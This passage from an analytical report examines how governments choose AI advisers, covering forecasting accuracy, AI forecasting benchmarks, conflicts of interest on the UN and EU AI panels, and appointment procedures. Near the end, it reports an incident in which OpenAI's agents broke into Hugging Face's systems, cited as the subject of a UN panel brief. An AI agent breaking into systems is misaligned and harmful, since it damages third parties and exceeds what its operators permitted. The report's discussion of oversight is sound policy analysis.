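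A newer criticism matters more for AI. Calleo (2026), in *Calibration scoring under dependent seed variables in Cooke's Classical Model*, points out that the calibration score assumes the seed questions are unrelated. If the answers all depend on one thing, a single surprise can push them all the same way and make a well-calibrated expert look incompetent. In Calleo's simulations, a test that should have rejected 5% of well-calibrated experts rejected up to 68%. In three real studies, 18 to 21 seed questions were only as informative as 11 to 13 unrelated ones, although Calleo warns that conclusions about individual experts depend on how one models the connection between questions.

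Seed questions about AI are especially likely to have this fault. Ten questions about test scores in a given year all depend on how fast AI improved that year. If B's ten questions carried only as much information as five unrelated ones, T would halve, raising B's calibration score from 0.0001 to about 0.014 and B's weight from under 0.1% to about 7%. A would still get far more weight, but the case for ignoring B would be weaker. A better set would also include questions about prices, laws, staffing or accidents.

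More seed questions also help, but they take more of the experts' time. Clemen thinks the model probably needs more than ten, according to *A Comparison of Prior Elicitation Aggregation using the Classical Method and SHELF* (2020). Time is less of a constraint when the "experts" are AI models, and *Uncertainty-Aware Trust Estimation for Multi-LLM Systems via Structured Expert Judgement* (2026) tested Cooke's weights on a panel of them. With five seed questions per subject, the weighted panel answered 85.85% of test questions correctly, slightly less than with a rival weighting scheme. With fifty, it answered 87.42% correctly and outperformed the rival scheme.

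### A forecasting tournament with AI questions

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a forecasting tournament on threats to humanity. The participants were 89 experts and 80 superforecasters, people who had been unusually accurate in earlier contests. They answered 172 questions, and the answers to 38 were known by mid-2025. These covered weapons and climate technology as well as AI.

Overall the two groups did about equally well, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*. The most and least accurate groups of participants were 0.18 standard deviations apart, while a sample of educated members of the public scored 1.82 standard deviations below the typical participant. But individual forecasters did not beat two simple formulas, one assuming no change and the other extending the current trend. Taking the median of the participants'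 forecasts improved accuracy by roughly one standard deviation. A government would therefore have gained much more by combining several people's answers than by choosing the right group to ask.

Every group forecast badly on the four AI questions. Three were about scores on standard tests: MATH (competition mathematics), MMLU (exam questions from many subjects) and QuALITY (reading comprehension). The fourth was about gold-level performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad, which AI systems achieved in July 2025. The table shows the probability each group assigned to what happened.

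| Outcome | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| MATH score | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| MMLU score | 25% | 7.2% |
| QuALITY score | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Olympiad gold | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

The averages match the four separate figures. How strongly the results favour the experts depends on how closely the four outcomes were connected. If the outcomes were unrelated, multiplying the probabilities would favour the experts by about 65 to 1. But it is nearer the truth to say that all four reflected the same unexpectedly fast progress in language models. That makes them closer to a single surprise, to which the experts had given about two and a half times as much probability.

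The climate forecasts are also evidence against simply preferring experts. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 per kilogram in 2024. The superforecasters' median forecast was $4.50 and the experts' was $3.50. In both fields the experts expected faster technical progress than the superforecasters did, which made them more accurate about AI and less accurate about hydrogen.

### A standing panel of forecasters

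The tournament happened once, but the institute now also runs the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, which surveys experts, superforecasters and the general public every month. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) explains that the panel asks for numerical answers because public debate about AI contains conflicting stories but little systematic evidence of what experts believe. Most of the questions concern 2030 or later, but some of the answers are already out of date.

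At the end of 2025, the panel's median expert expected the best AI score on a set of hard programming problems to be 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon after the survey closed. A reader replied that this meant solving five problems out of 15, and that earlier models had already solved three between them. So part of the error was bad luck with a small test, but a score forecast for the end of 2030 should not have been reached within a few weeks.

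In spring 2026 the panel forecast the longest software task AI could complete with 80% reliability by the end of the year, measured by how long the task takes a human expert. The median expert said 3.4 hours and the median superforecaster said 3.5, up from 1.5 hours when the survey opened. Before the survey closed, an Anthropic model had reached 3 hours and 6 minutes, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*.

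Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared these and other forecasts with 18 months of events. Superforecasters and the public had underestimated progress most, experts had done better, and the leaders of AI companies had been slightly too optimistic. More than 1,000 AI researchers surveyed in December 2024 gave a median date of about 2054 for AI to solve a famous open mathematical problem, such as a Millennium Prize problem. AI seems to have solved a Millennium Prize problem in September 2026, and by October it had solved hundreds of other important open problems. Todd, who sits on the panel, had given such a breakthrough a 7% chance by the end of 2027. Most forecasters were right, however, that AI would not yet have large effects on GDP or employment. Todd chose which forecasts to compare, and nearly all of them depend on how quickly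 AI improved, so they share the fault Calleo describes.

The wording of the panel's questions also matters. *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey* criticises a question that asked panellists to choose between scenarios. The baseline scenario may already have described faster progress than many of them would have predicted unprompted, which makes their answers hard to interpret.

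### AI forecasters as a benchmark

Governments can now compare human advisers with AI forecasters. In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several AI systems had become statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters on ForecastBench, the institute's running test of AI forecasts. Some of the test's questions come from data such as share prices, and others from prediction markets and forecasting websites. The top AI system was from the company Cassi AI.

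"Statistically indistinguishable" is a modest claim, since a test can miss a real difference when it has too little data. The comparison also relies on superforecasters' predictions that the institute last collected in 2024. The AI systems answer different questions, so the institute has to adjust for difficulty, and it acknowledges that this adjustment becomes less reliable over time.

Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions, made this its main objection. In *Not So Fast*, it complains that the institute compares improving machines with a fixed set of forecasts from people who worked largely alone and hardly updated them, whereas superforecasters normally work in teams and revise often. The company also suspects that some systems mostly copy market prices, because an earlier model's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with the prices it was shown. In the company's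 *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench*, a forecaster adds that with new systems tested every two weeks, one will eventually pass by chance. Good Judgment has a commercial reason to defend human forecasters, but most of these points are fair.

A competition on the forecasting website Metaculus avoids several of them. Its professional forecasters answer the same new questions as the AI systems, can discuss them with one another, and have three days for each. The AI systems can't see the professionals' forecasts. Metaculus' *FutureEval Spring Results* compared ten professionals with the ten best AI systems on 99 questions in early 2026, and the professionals' lead was too small to rule out luck. Wilson (2026) reports in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* that the lead then shrank to 0.26 points per question. On a yes-or-no question, this is roughly the difference between giving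 the true outcome a 50% chance and giving it 49.9%. A year earlier the lead had been 20 points, or about 50% against 41%. Good Judgment had cited Metaculus as evidence that people still led "by a large margin", which is no longer true.

Four of the ten professionals still beat every individual AI system in the summer. But most advisers are not professional forecasters, so a ministry could compare a candidate with an AI system by giving both the same near-term questions. The comparison would cost little, since hobbyists built seven of the top ten systems in the spring contest. A candidate who did worse than the system would have to offer something other than forecasts. The ministry would need to watch the candidate answer, to prevent copying from an AI system.

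### From a good record to good advice

The argument for choosing advisers by their track record has three premises, all partly true: that people who have forecast well will continue to do so, that forecasts on the questions ministers face can be scored, and that a good forecaster can give a minister usable reasons.

Past accuracy predicts future accuracy on similar questions over a short period. Metaculus picks its team of AI systems by their results on questions the professionals never see. In the summer contest, that team came within 0.26 points of the professionals, while a team of all 274 systems was 12 points behind. Colson and Cooke's split-sample results also support choosing by performance, though less strongly.

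A forecaster's record on one kind of question is weaker evidence of their accuracy on another. Superforecasters mostly earned that title by forecasting geopolitics, and they did worse than the experts on AI. Judging long-term forecasts by a short-term record is a bigger problem. In the 2022 tournament, the Forecasting Research Institute found almost no correlation between accuracy on the short-term questions and beliefs about the risk of catastrophe by 2100. The best short-term forecasters didn't favour one side, so choosing advisers by score wouldn't tell a government whom to believe about that risk. They may still be more accurate over the long term, but nobody knows the long-term answers yet.

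Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* found something similar among 421 people who forecast that year's events. As a group they were close on most AI test scores and far too low on AI companies' revenue. Those who expected machines to surpass people at every task by 2030 forecast about as accurately as those who expected it later, so their track records would not have helped a minister decide between the two views. More questions from the tournament resolve in 2030, which may help, but most of today's decisions have to be made before then.

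Answers to many policy questions can't be scored. Whether a government should license frontier AI models depends partly on values, so no outcome will show that an adviser's answer was right. Forecasters can still predict what licensing would lead to. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) recommends asking for forecasts under different policies, and notes that knowing an event has a 20% chance of happening is little help in judging whether a given decision would change it. But a government adopts only one policy, so nobody can score the forecasts for the others. The experts in the Brexit study faced the same difficulty, since Britain could leave the EU in only one way.

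Forecasts of rare disasters are also hard to score. Suppose two advisers forecast every year whether there will be a catastrophic AI accident. One always says 0%, the other always says 2%, and the true chance is 2%. In each quiet year, the first adviser gets a Brier score of 0 and the second gets 0.0004, where lower is better. If an accident happens in year 50, the first adviser's average over the 50 years is 0.02 and the second's is 0.0196. The complacent adviser would therefore look slightly better for 49 years and almost as good afterwards. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022), in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, accept that forecasting tournaments fit such subjects poorly, because feedback is slow and good stand-ins for the long-run outcome are hard to find. This admission is more persuasive because Tetlock is one of the best-known advocates of tournaments.

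A minister also needs to know the reasons behind a forecast, and accurate forecasters don't always give them. Of the 421 people in the 2025 survey, only a few dozen explained their answers. Of the 33 explanations of revenue forecasts, 22 were too vague to show which figure the forecaster was predicting. Metaculus chooses its professional forecasters for both their accuracy and their history of clear explanations.

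Forecasters can also agree on a number but disagree about the cause. On the institute's standing panel, some attributed the high valuations of AI companies to a financial bubble, while others expected AI agents to bring in much more revenue without more staff. A finance minister would want to respond differently to each explanation, even if the forecasts were the same.

An expert's reasons can be tested to some extent. The 2022 tournament rewarded participants for explanations that made other people's forecasts more accurate, and a government could try the same with candidates for a panel. But this works only for questions answered soon enough to show whether the explanations helped. On the long-term risks, the experts and superforecasters didn't converge even with months to argue and money at stake, according to Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament*.

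## Independence and conflicts of interest

An expert with an excellent forecasting record might still slant their advice to please an employer or protect an investment. Four related terms are easy to confuse. A tie is any connection between an expert and someone with a stake in the advice, such as a job, a grant, shares or a relative's employment. A conflict of interest is a tie that could bias the expert's judgement, whether or not it does. Bias means that the judgement has shifted. Capture means that a public body serves the interests of those it oversees, so the term applies to institutions rather than people.

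Suppose a professor owns shares in a company that sells AI tutoring software. If a ministry asks the professor about AI in air traffic control, the shares are a tie but hardly a conflict. If it asks whether schools should buy tutoring software, the shares are a conflict, even if the professor would give the same answer without them. The advice is biased only if the shares changed it, and usually nobody can find that out, perhaps not even the professor. Rules therefore deal mostly with conflicts, because officials can establish who owns shares.

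An expert with no conflict of interest may still be biased by being too fond of a theory. A panel whose members have no ties to industry could also be captured, and end up serving industry's interests, if companies supplied all the data it worked from.

### Independence from whom

Most debate concerns independence from companies. Tony Oweke, who represented 134 developing countries in the UN's negotiations on AI, recalls in *The UN’s AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* wide agreement that the UN's scientific panel needed protection from big technology firms. Independence from governments was more contentious. Developing countries wanted governments to have a loose link to the panel and a greater role in nominating experts, while richer countries opposed any channel for government influence. Both positions have merit, because scientists lose credibility if governments steer them and may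 become irrelevant if governments have no part in their work.

Governments approve the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC)'s summary for policymakers line by line. Five researchers at Umeå University in Sweden regard this as the IPCC's sharpest independence problem (Tucker, Dignum and colleagues, 2026, *UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence*). The UN's AI panel has no such step, and its findings are not subject to UN review or approval, according to the United Nations' *FAQ*. A government can still influence individual members through their jobs or research grants. When the General Assembly appointed the panel, Ukraine raised a possible conflict of interest involving an expert Russia had nominated, as Digital Watch's *UN General Assembly appoints experts to the Independent International Scientific Panel* reports.

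Funders can have interests of their own. A government that pays for a panel may want its national AI industry to do well, and a foundation's money may have come from the technology industry. A panel that needs funding again next year has a reason not to annoy its funders, even if they ask for nothing in return.

Experts can also lack independence from one another because they share a school of thought. In June 2026 Maria Ressa, the journalist who co-chairs the UN panel with Yoshua Bengio, told the General Assembly that the panel had relied on the International AI Safety Report (UN Transcripts, *Informal meeting of the plenary to hear a briefing*, 2026). Bengio also chairs that report, so it and the panel's document are not independent of each other.

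Tucker and colleagues complain that the UN panel's preliminary report emphasizes frontier AI and catastrophic risk, which matches the research agendas of some of the panel's most prominent members. They don't doubt those members' integrity, but they object that the panel didn't explain how it ranked its topics, so readers can't tell whether the emphasis reflects the evidence or the membership. Salvaggio (2026), in *How the UN's Scientific Panel Erases Human Responsibility for AI*, objects that the report's definition of AI leaves out the people who develop and train it. A declaration of shareholdings wouldn't reveal influences of this kind. An expert's publications might, but it wouldn't be sensible to ban people from a panel for having opinions about its subject.

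### Comparing the remedies

The strictest remedy is to exclude people with conflicts of interest, as the EU does for the panel that advises on enforcing the AI Act. Article 10 of the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* (2025) prohibits members from working for or having a contract with a provider of AI systems or general-purpose models during their term, where this could affect their independence. The ban covers providers of any AI system, so a job at a small firm selling AI recruitment software could count as well as one at OpenAI. Members must also declare any interest that others might reasonably think compromises their independence, including the circumstances of close relatives, and update the declaration when something changes. The AI Office can dismiss those who don't comply.

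Disclosure is a milder measure, and institutions differ in who gets to see what experts disclose. Tucker and colleagues report that the European Medicines Agency publishes individual experts' forms in a searchable database, while the World Health Organization discloses members' interests ahead of meetings and reports. At the IPCC, experts disclose their interests confidentially and a standing committee reviews them. The EU's AI panel is among the more open bodies, because the Commission must publish panel members' declarations.

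Publishing experts' declarations of interests lets journalists and rival experts notice an omission, or a tie whose importance an official would miss. Experts may answer more fully about private matters, such as a spouse's finances, if a committee reviews their answers confidentially, but the public then has to trust the committee. The committee can also act on a conflict, whereas publication alone leaves readers to decide how much to discount the expert's advice. Readers often can't judge this, because a form that lists a shareholding doesn't show how much it affected the owner's judgement.

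Recusal, or standing aside from a task because of a conflict of interest, works well when the conflict is narrow. The Commission considers possible conflicts when it assigns work to members of the EU panel. If it also hires a member to evaluate a model and thinks this could compromise a task the member already has, it must give that task to someone else. A member who once worked with one developer could therefore stand aside from that developer's case and still work on others. Recusal works badly for broad interests. Someone with most of their savings in a frontier AI company has a stake in nearly everything an AI panel discusses, and would have to stand aside from almost all of its work.

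Cooling-off periods address conflicts of interest that arise from past and future jobs. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) recommends them for people moving in either direction between AI companies and the organisations that audit them. An auditor who hopes to work for a company next year has a reason to be lenient with it now. The EU regulation has no equivalent for panel members. Its ban applies only during the two-year term, so an expert could leave a developer shortly before joining the panel and return soon after. A waiting period would prevent this, but the expert's inside knowledge would become outdated during the wait.

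Governments can balance a panel by choosing members whose interests should offset each other. Of these remedies, only this one addresses bias from members' schools of thought. It works for companies when their interests conflict, for example when one firm publishes its models and another keeps them closed. But both firms may want light regulation, and adding the second then makes the panel less balanced on that question.

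### Members who test models for AI companies

The EU's ban is harder to apply to people whose employers test AI models. For example, Charlotte Stix sits on the EU panel, and a paper led by Miles Brundage lists Stix as working at Apollo Research, which tests frontier models, sometimes by arrangement with their developers. Brundage is also on the panel and works at AVERI, an institute that promotes AI auditing.

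The ban in Article 10 concerns the expert's own job and contracts. When a testing organisation signs an agreement with a developer, its employees do not become parties to it, so the ban doesn't clearly apply to them. The organisation may still depend on the developer for access to models, without which it would have much less to offer. Others might reasonably think this dependence compromises the expert, so it belongs in the declaration. Anyone who pays for a chatbot has a contract with a provider, so the Commission could hardly read the ban literally. Its willingness to appoint people from this field suggests that it reads the ban narrowly and handles other interests through disclosure and the assignment of tasks.

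This seems a reasonable compromise, because testers are among the few outsiders with hands-on knowledge of frontier models. But a declaration may omit the most important facts. Brundage and colleagues write that the public can rarely see the terms on which developers grant access, and that developers can substantially influence the timing, scope and publication of assessments. A member may declare that their employer tests a company's models without saying whether the company could stop the employer from publishing a bad result. Brundage and colleagues call for mandatory disclosure of auditors' financial relationships. Several of them work for testing organisations, which would have to make these disclosures but would also gain business if governments took up the paper's main proposal, more auditing.

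Another gap is that Article 10 specifically bans jobs and contracts but not shareholdings. Panel members would have to declare shares, and the Commission could decide that a large holding is incompatible with the general requirement to be independent, but such a holding would not automatically disqualify a member. A former employee who was paid partly in stock could satisfy the ban on employment and still have a fortune that depends on the company's success.

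The regulation also leaves enforcement of the conflict-of-interest rules to the people the panel advises. The AI Office and the Commission's in-house research centre form the panel's secretariat, which identifies and manages conflicts. The AI Office can dismiss members over their interests, even though the panel may have to tell the office that it has overlooked a dangerous model. Members have some protection because they can prepare warnings about models without waiting for the Commission to ask.

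### Evidence that ties affect judgement

Researchers have studied conflicts of interest most in medicine. Company-sponsored drug studies tend to reach conclusions more favourable to the product than other studies do. Bias need not explain the whole gap, because companies may mostly pay for trials of drugs they already expect to work. Drug regulators' advisory committees allow a more direct test, because their members vote on a particular company's product and researchers can compare the votes of members with and without ties to that company.

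AI panels offer fewer chances for such comparisons. The UN panel summarises research, so a biased member could influence the summary through the choice of topics or the wording of a paragraph, and there would be no votes to analyse. The EU panel is closer to a drug committee. It can send the AI Office a qualified alert, a formal warning about a model that the office must evaluate, if a majority of its 60 members agree. That takes 31 votes, so a few members with ties would seldom decide the result. They could have more influence as authors, because the Commission may give a task to one lead author and two contributors. The Commission publishes members' interests but doesn't have to publish how they voted, so outsiders may be unable to repeat the medical studies on this panel.

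Companies also influence the evidence that panels read. Oweke argues that industry funding has skewed AI research towards commercial uses and away from effects on society, and notes that employees of some big technology firms have accused their employers of suppressing unfavourable research. Tucker and colleagues found that the UN panel's report relies heavily on evidence from developers, or from organisations close to them, for its claims about what AI can do, even though the report warns that developers carry out many safety assessments of their own systems. Replacing the panel's members wouldn't solve this, because 40 people with no ties to industry would have to read much the same studies. The panel's members could at least state who produced each result and how much they discounted it.

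The medical evidence is a good reason to take conflicts of interest seriously in AI, but it doesn't measure their effect on a panel. In a trial, a drug company simply wants its drug to look safe and effective, but an AI company may want its model to look safe to regulators and powerful to investors. Even the direction of the bias could therefore depend on the question.

### The dispute over the UN panel

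An early draft of the UN panel's founding rules from the United Nations (2025) only encouraged candidates to disclose their conflicts of interest, but a later draft from the United Nations (2025) required it. The final resolution, the UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025), also requires candidates to disclose financial, professional and personal interests when nominated, and members to keep doing so. It does not require anyone to publish these disclosures, although it calls for donors' contributions to be public. It bars employees of the UN system from the panel but not employees of AI companies, and allows up to two members from the same organisation.

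Oweke counts four members, out of 40, whose main jobs are at big American technology firms. The United Nations' *Panel Members* page lists people at Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and Salesforce, and a managing director at Sberbank, a Russian bank. Under the EU's rule, all five would probably have to give up their job or their seat, and so might several members who run or co-founded smaller AI firms. The UN's earlier advisory body on AI also included company staff, such as Mira Murati, then OpenAI's chief technology officer, according to the United Nations' *Members of the High-level Advisory Body on Artificial Intelligence*.

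At the General Assembly's briefing in June 2026, the EU asked how the panel managed conflicts in practice, given its members' links to technology companies and AI labs. It also wanted safeguards to keep those organisations out of the panel's internal deliberations. Bengio had just explained that every member could read all the working groups' drafts and attend all their meetings. This openness helps 40 strangers write a report together, but it also gives any member who works for a company the same access.

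Ressa acknowledged that governments and a "heavily industry-funded field" still influence experts when they meet. In her closing reply she gave four reasons to trust the panel: its members are diverse, they serve as individuals, they draft collectively so that anyone can object, and they keep in touch with every region. Collective drafting is a safeguard, because one biased member would have to get a sentence past 39 others. But none of the four is a procedure for deciding when a member should stand aside. At the same meeting, Bengio asked the assembled governments, from which the panel is supposed to be independent, to keep funding its retreats.

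Tucker and colleagues at Umeå published their criticism a week after the preliminary report came out. They point out that the report names its funders (Germany, Japan, Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund) but doesn't give amounts or conditions, or separate money from help in kind. A reader can't tell, for instance, whether Spain gave cash, helped with the panel's April retreat in Madrid, or both. The report also contains no declarations of members' interests. The researchers object that the public has to take the panel's independence on trust, though they say this isn't evidence of capture.

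They propose that the panel publish its method for weighing evidence and reaching conclusions, publish records of its deliberations, and show where members disagree. They also propose full declarations of interests and funding, backed by a standing committee with rules on recusal. Donors would pay into a common pool, so that no government's money is linked to a particular output. A firewall would separate the scientific work from the secretariat, which sits in a UN office with its own policy agenda.

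There is a strong case for publishing declarations of interest, since it costs little and the EU already does it. The researchers leave this step to governments and the UN secretariat, but the panel may not need to wait for them. According to Oweke, the resolution left the panel's leaders to write its rules of procedure, whereas at the IPCC a plenary of all member states decides the policy on conflicts of interest. By keeping governments at a distance, the UN left the experts to regulate their own ties to industry, so they could publish their interests voluntarily.

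Publishing the deliberations is riskier because the panel includes members from China, Iran and Russia, whose governments could read a detailed record of who said what. A summary without names would protect these members better, but it would make it harder to spot a member who always takes an employer's side.

In September, *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest After Byline Times Exposes AI Panel's Ties* (Ahmed, 2026) reported that the panel had close ties to donors who had financed OpenAI and Anthropic, and that the UN had acknowledged "conflicts" of interest. Such ties connect experts to the companies only indirectly, through the donors. How much this matters depends on whether the donor still has a stake in the company and whether the expert needs the donor's money again. Acknowledging a conflict is not the same as admitting bias, since a conflict can exist without affecting the panel's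 work.

In October, three of the Umeå researchers still listed the panel's "structural opacity" among their complaints in *The UN's AI Panel Sees Misalignment. We See Corporate (Mis)Behavior* (Tucker, Dignum and Ericson, 2026). Most of the article concerns the panel's first thematic brief, on an incident in which OpenAI's agents broke into systems belonging to Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The researchers argue that the brief treats a failure of corporate oversight as a technical fault in the model, and so shifts blame away from OpenAI.

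That framing would suit AI companies, but one would also expect it from safety researchers who sincerely worry about losing control of AI. Readers can't tell from the text alone which influence was at work, or whether the panel simply judged the evidence that way. The brief was also not entirely convenient for industry, since it was about an OpenAI failure and attributed the agents' conduct to "deliberate corporate choices" about training and deployment. Published declarations of interests would let readers check whether its drafters had anything to gain, though they wouldn't settle the argument.

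The critics also have ties, which they disclose. Virginia Dignum served on the UN body that recommended creating the panel, the Umeå lab receives EU and Wallenberg grants, and Tech Policy Press, which published both articles, has received money from the Omidyar Network. These ties don't make the criticism wrong, but they show how hard it is to find someone who knows this field well and has no connection to anyone in it.

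### What exclusion costs

Excluding everyone who works for an AI company or owns shares in one rules out many of the best-informed candidates. A ban on company staff alone seems workable, since the European Commission filled all 60 seats on its panel under one, mostly with academics. There are enough qualified people to fill a panel, then, but they may not know what happens inside a frontier company.

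Some invented numbers show when the trade is worth making. Suppose a ministry wants to know how many months it will be until AI can do a certain job. Outsiders' estimates have a random error of 20 months. Insiders know more, so their random error is only 10 months, but they all lean 8 months in the same direction. If the random errors are unrelated, averaging the estimates of n advisers gives a typical error of:

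√(bias² + random error² ÷ n)

| Typical error, in months | One adviser | Ten advisers |
|---|---|---|
| Outsiders | 20.0 | 6.3 |
| Insiders | 12.8 | 8.6 |
| Outsiders who also share an 8-month bias | 21.5 | 10.2 |

A minister with a single adviser should choose an insider. With five or more advisers, outsiders do better, because averaging reduces their random errors but does not reduce the insiders' shared bias. This advantage disappears if the outsiders share a bias of their own, as they might if they all belonged to one school of thought. Admitting a few insiders can also help. A panel of two insiders and eight unbiased outsiders has a typical error of 6.0 months, slightly lower than that of ten outsiders. This assumes that each member has equal influence, but the insiders may have more if only they sound sure of the facts.

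Governments can also get inside knowledge from AI companies without appointing their staff to expert panels. The EU panel can hold public hearings with companies and, if a third of its members agree, ask the Commission to demand information from a developer. The AI Office decides whether the request is necessary and proportionate. A panel with these powers loses less knowledge by excluding company staff.

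The UN panel can't compel companies to disclose information, so it has more to gain from members who work in industry. But employees generally can't reveal their employer's secrets, even to the panel. They can explain how training works or which published results their colleagues distrust, and a former employee or an independent tester might be able to do the same with less of a conflict of interest. Before accepting an insider's conflict of interest in exchange for their knowledge, a government should find out how much of that knowledge the insider is free to share.

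## How panel members are appointed

Forecasting scores and declarations of interest help only if the people who appoint a panel's members consider them. Panels differ in who appoints their members and who can veto a candidate.

In an open call, anyone can apply and an official chooses among the applicants, so an expert who never applies can't be appointed. When governments nominate the members, each government fills one place and has no say over the rest. When a chair recruits the members, the chair can turn anyone away, so the choice of chair is the most important decision.

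National academies can also choose panel members. In January 2026 the US Congress told NASA to commission the National Academies, the country's main scientific advisory bodies, to study recent changes at its Goddard research centre. The Academies' *Assessment of the Technical and Scientific Capabilities at NASA Goddard* describes the study committee as "appropriately knowledgeable and balanced". American law bars a federal agency from using such advice if officials managed or controlled the committee, so NASA can't quietly remove a critic. With political appointment, by contrast, a president or minister picks the advisers personally.

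| Procedure | Example | Who can keep a candidate off |
|---|---|---|
| Open call | EU's AI panel | European Commission |
| Open call, then a vote | UN's AI panel | Secretary-General (any one name) or General Assembly (the whole list) |
| Government nomination | Advisers to the International AI Safety Report | Each government, for its own nominee |
| Choice by a chair | Writers of the International AI Safety Report | The chair |
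| Choice by an academy | US National Academies committees | The academy |
| Political appointment | US president's science council | The president |

### Negotiating the UN panel

UN member states spent much of 2025 deciding who should hold the veto over their AI panel. A UN paper from February proposed open nominations overseen by a selection committee. In March, Costa Rica and Spain, which led the talks, published a first draft that proposed two bodies. According to CADE's *Zero draft resolution for Scientific Panel on AI and Global Dialogue*, the Secretary-General would appoint a committee of 20 experts, and the General Assembly would elect 40 advisers.

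The next draft, in May, proposed a single panel of 40, to be appointed by a separate committee of 20. CADE's *Revised draft UNGA resolution for Scientific Panel on AI and Global Dialogue* explains that member states would nominate half of this committee and the Secretary-General would appoint the other half. A June draft dropped the committee. Instead, the Secretary-General would hold an open call and recommend 40 people for the Assembly to appoint. The final resolution kept this arrangement.

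The main dispute was over how much say governments should have, with developing countries wanting more and richer countries wanting none. Global Partners Digital's *Final Stretch, High Stakes* (2025) reports that after the June draft, the Group of 77 (the main bloc of developing countries) and China said they could not support the text. Global Partners Digital, which campaigns for human rights in technology policy, by contrast objected that the new appointment process was "more state-centric" and wanted groups outside government to have a bigger part in choosing members.

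That criticism seems about half right. Under the May draft, people nominated by governments would have helped to pick individual members, while under the UN General Assembly's June draft governments only vote on names that the Secretary-General has picked. But a later change in wording favoured governments. Under the June draft, the Secretary-General was to give "due consideration" to nominations from member states "and other nominations", whereas the final text mentions only those from member states. A government's candidate therefore has a small advantage on paper, although no government can insist on one.

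In *AIGI Proposal for UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI*, Morse, Trager and Lall (2025) proposed stricter eligibility rules and more government control over appointments. Anyone currently working for a government or a company would be excluded. A council of 40 states would then approve the remaining candidates by a two-thirds majority, so any 14 states could block the list. They cite civil aviation, where a council of 36 states appoints the expert body on air navigation, and argue that countries are more likely to use a panel's work if they have some indirect influence over it.

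Government involvement can also slow a panel's work. Governments appoint the leadership bodies of the UN's panels on climate change and biodiversity, and they review the panels' draft reports. Oweke puts the climate panel's assessment cycle at six to seven years and the biodiversity panel's at three years. The AI panel has to report every year.

### From 2,600 applications to 40 members

The UN's call for candidates ran from 25 September to 31 October 2025. It covered subjects from robotics and AI safety to agriculture and international law. Candidates filled in a form in English and sent a CV of up to three pages, according to the United Nations' *Open Call for Candidates*. More than 2,600 people from over 140 countries applied, or about 65 for each place.

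Members serve for three years without pay. A professor or a company employee can afford this more easily than a freelance researcher, so the unpaid terms probably limited who applied. The resolution encourages donors to pay for travel from developing countries, but this doesn't replace lost income.

The International Telecommunication Union, UNESCO and the UN Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies reviewed the candidates. The United Nations says that they assessed everyone on expertise in AI and related fields. Discipline, region, gender, the inclusion of developing countries and government nominations were also factors in choosing the final 40. The resolution allowed no more than two members of the same nationality. All three bodies now help to staff the panel's secretariat, so they work for experts they helped to choose.

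António Guterres, then Secretary-General, announced the list of 19 women and 21 men on 4 February 2026. They were nationals of 37 countries, according to the list published by IISD, a research institute on sustainable development. China, Germany and the United States had two members each, and the other countries had one each.

The Assembly made the final decision eight days later. Such appointments often pass without a vote, but the United States asked for a recorded one. The Assembly approved the appointments by 117 votes to two (the United States and Paraguay), with Tunisia and Ukraine abstaining, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members*. The other 72 of the UN's 193 members did not vote.

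The American delegate called the panel "a significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence", an objection that didn't depend on who its members were. The Associated Press' *UN approves science panel on AI impact* reports that the delegate also complained of "the nontransparent way" in which the UN had chosen them. This second complaint has some merit. The UN published its criteria, but its public account of the selection doesn't explain how the reviewers weighed expertise against region or gender, or which other candidates were nearly chosen.

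Ukraine objected only to the expert Russia had nominated. But the Assembly voted on all 40 names together, so Ukraine could not vote against that person without voting against the other 39. The Secretary-General could reject any applicant, but no single government could veto a member.

### The EU panel

The European Commission opened its call in June 2025 and closed it on 14 September. It announced the 60 members on 1 June 2026, more than eight months after the call closed. The UN took three and a half months from its deadline to the vote.

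The EU wanted a narrower group of people. Applicants needed a doctorate or equivalent experience, a record of scientific impact and evidence of expertise in at least one of eight areas. The European Commission's *Call for Expression of Interest for the Establishment of a Scientific Panel* (2025) lists these areas, which include testing models, offensive hacking and measuring the computing power used in training. A public authority in the applicant's country could vouch for their expertise, but the Commission, not national governments, chose the members. It had to consult a board of member states about the size of the panel, but not about whom to appoint.

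The EU's rules on nationality are more detailed than the UN's. The European Commission's regulation requires between one and three members from each EU country and from each of Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway, which belong to the wider European Economic Area. Nationals of these 30 countries must hold at least four-fifths of the seats. On a panel of 60, that leaves up to 12 seats for nationals of other countries.

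The European Commission's published list has 49 members from these countries and 11 from outside, including Yoshua Bengio. Every EU country has at least one member, and Belgium, France, Germany, Italy, Poland, Spain and Sweden have the maximum of three. Liechtenstein has none, which the regulation permits when a country has no suitable applicant. If the panel would otherwise be short of an important kind of expertise, the Commission may also depart from the one-to-three rule, but not from the four-fifths rule.

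The gender rule is weaker. When two candidates are equally qualified, the Commission must prefer the one from the underrepresented gender. This matters more often if the Commission sorts candidates into a few broad bands than if it ranks them one by one, because broad bands produce more ties.

Qualified applicants who are not appointed stay on a reserve list for the length of the term, and the Commission can use the list to replace any member it dismisses. This makes the conflict-of-interest rules easier to enforce, because the Commission can remove a member without leaving the seat empty for months.

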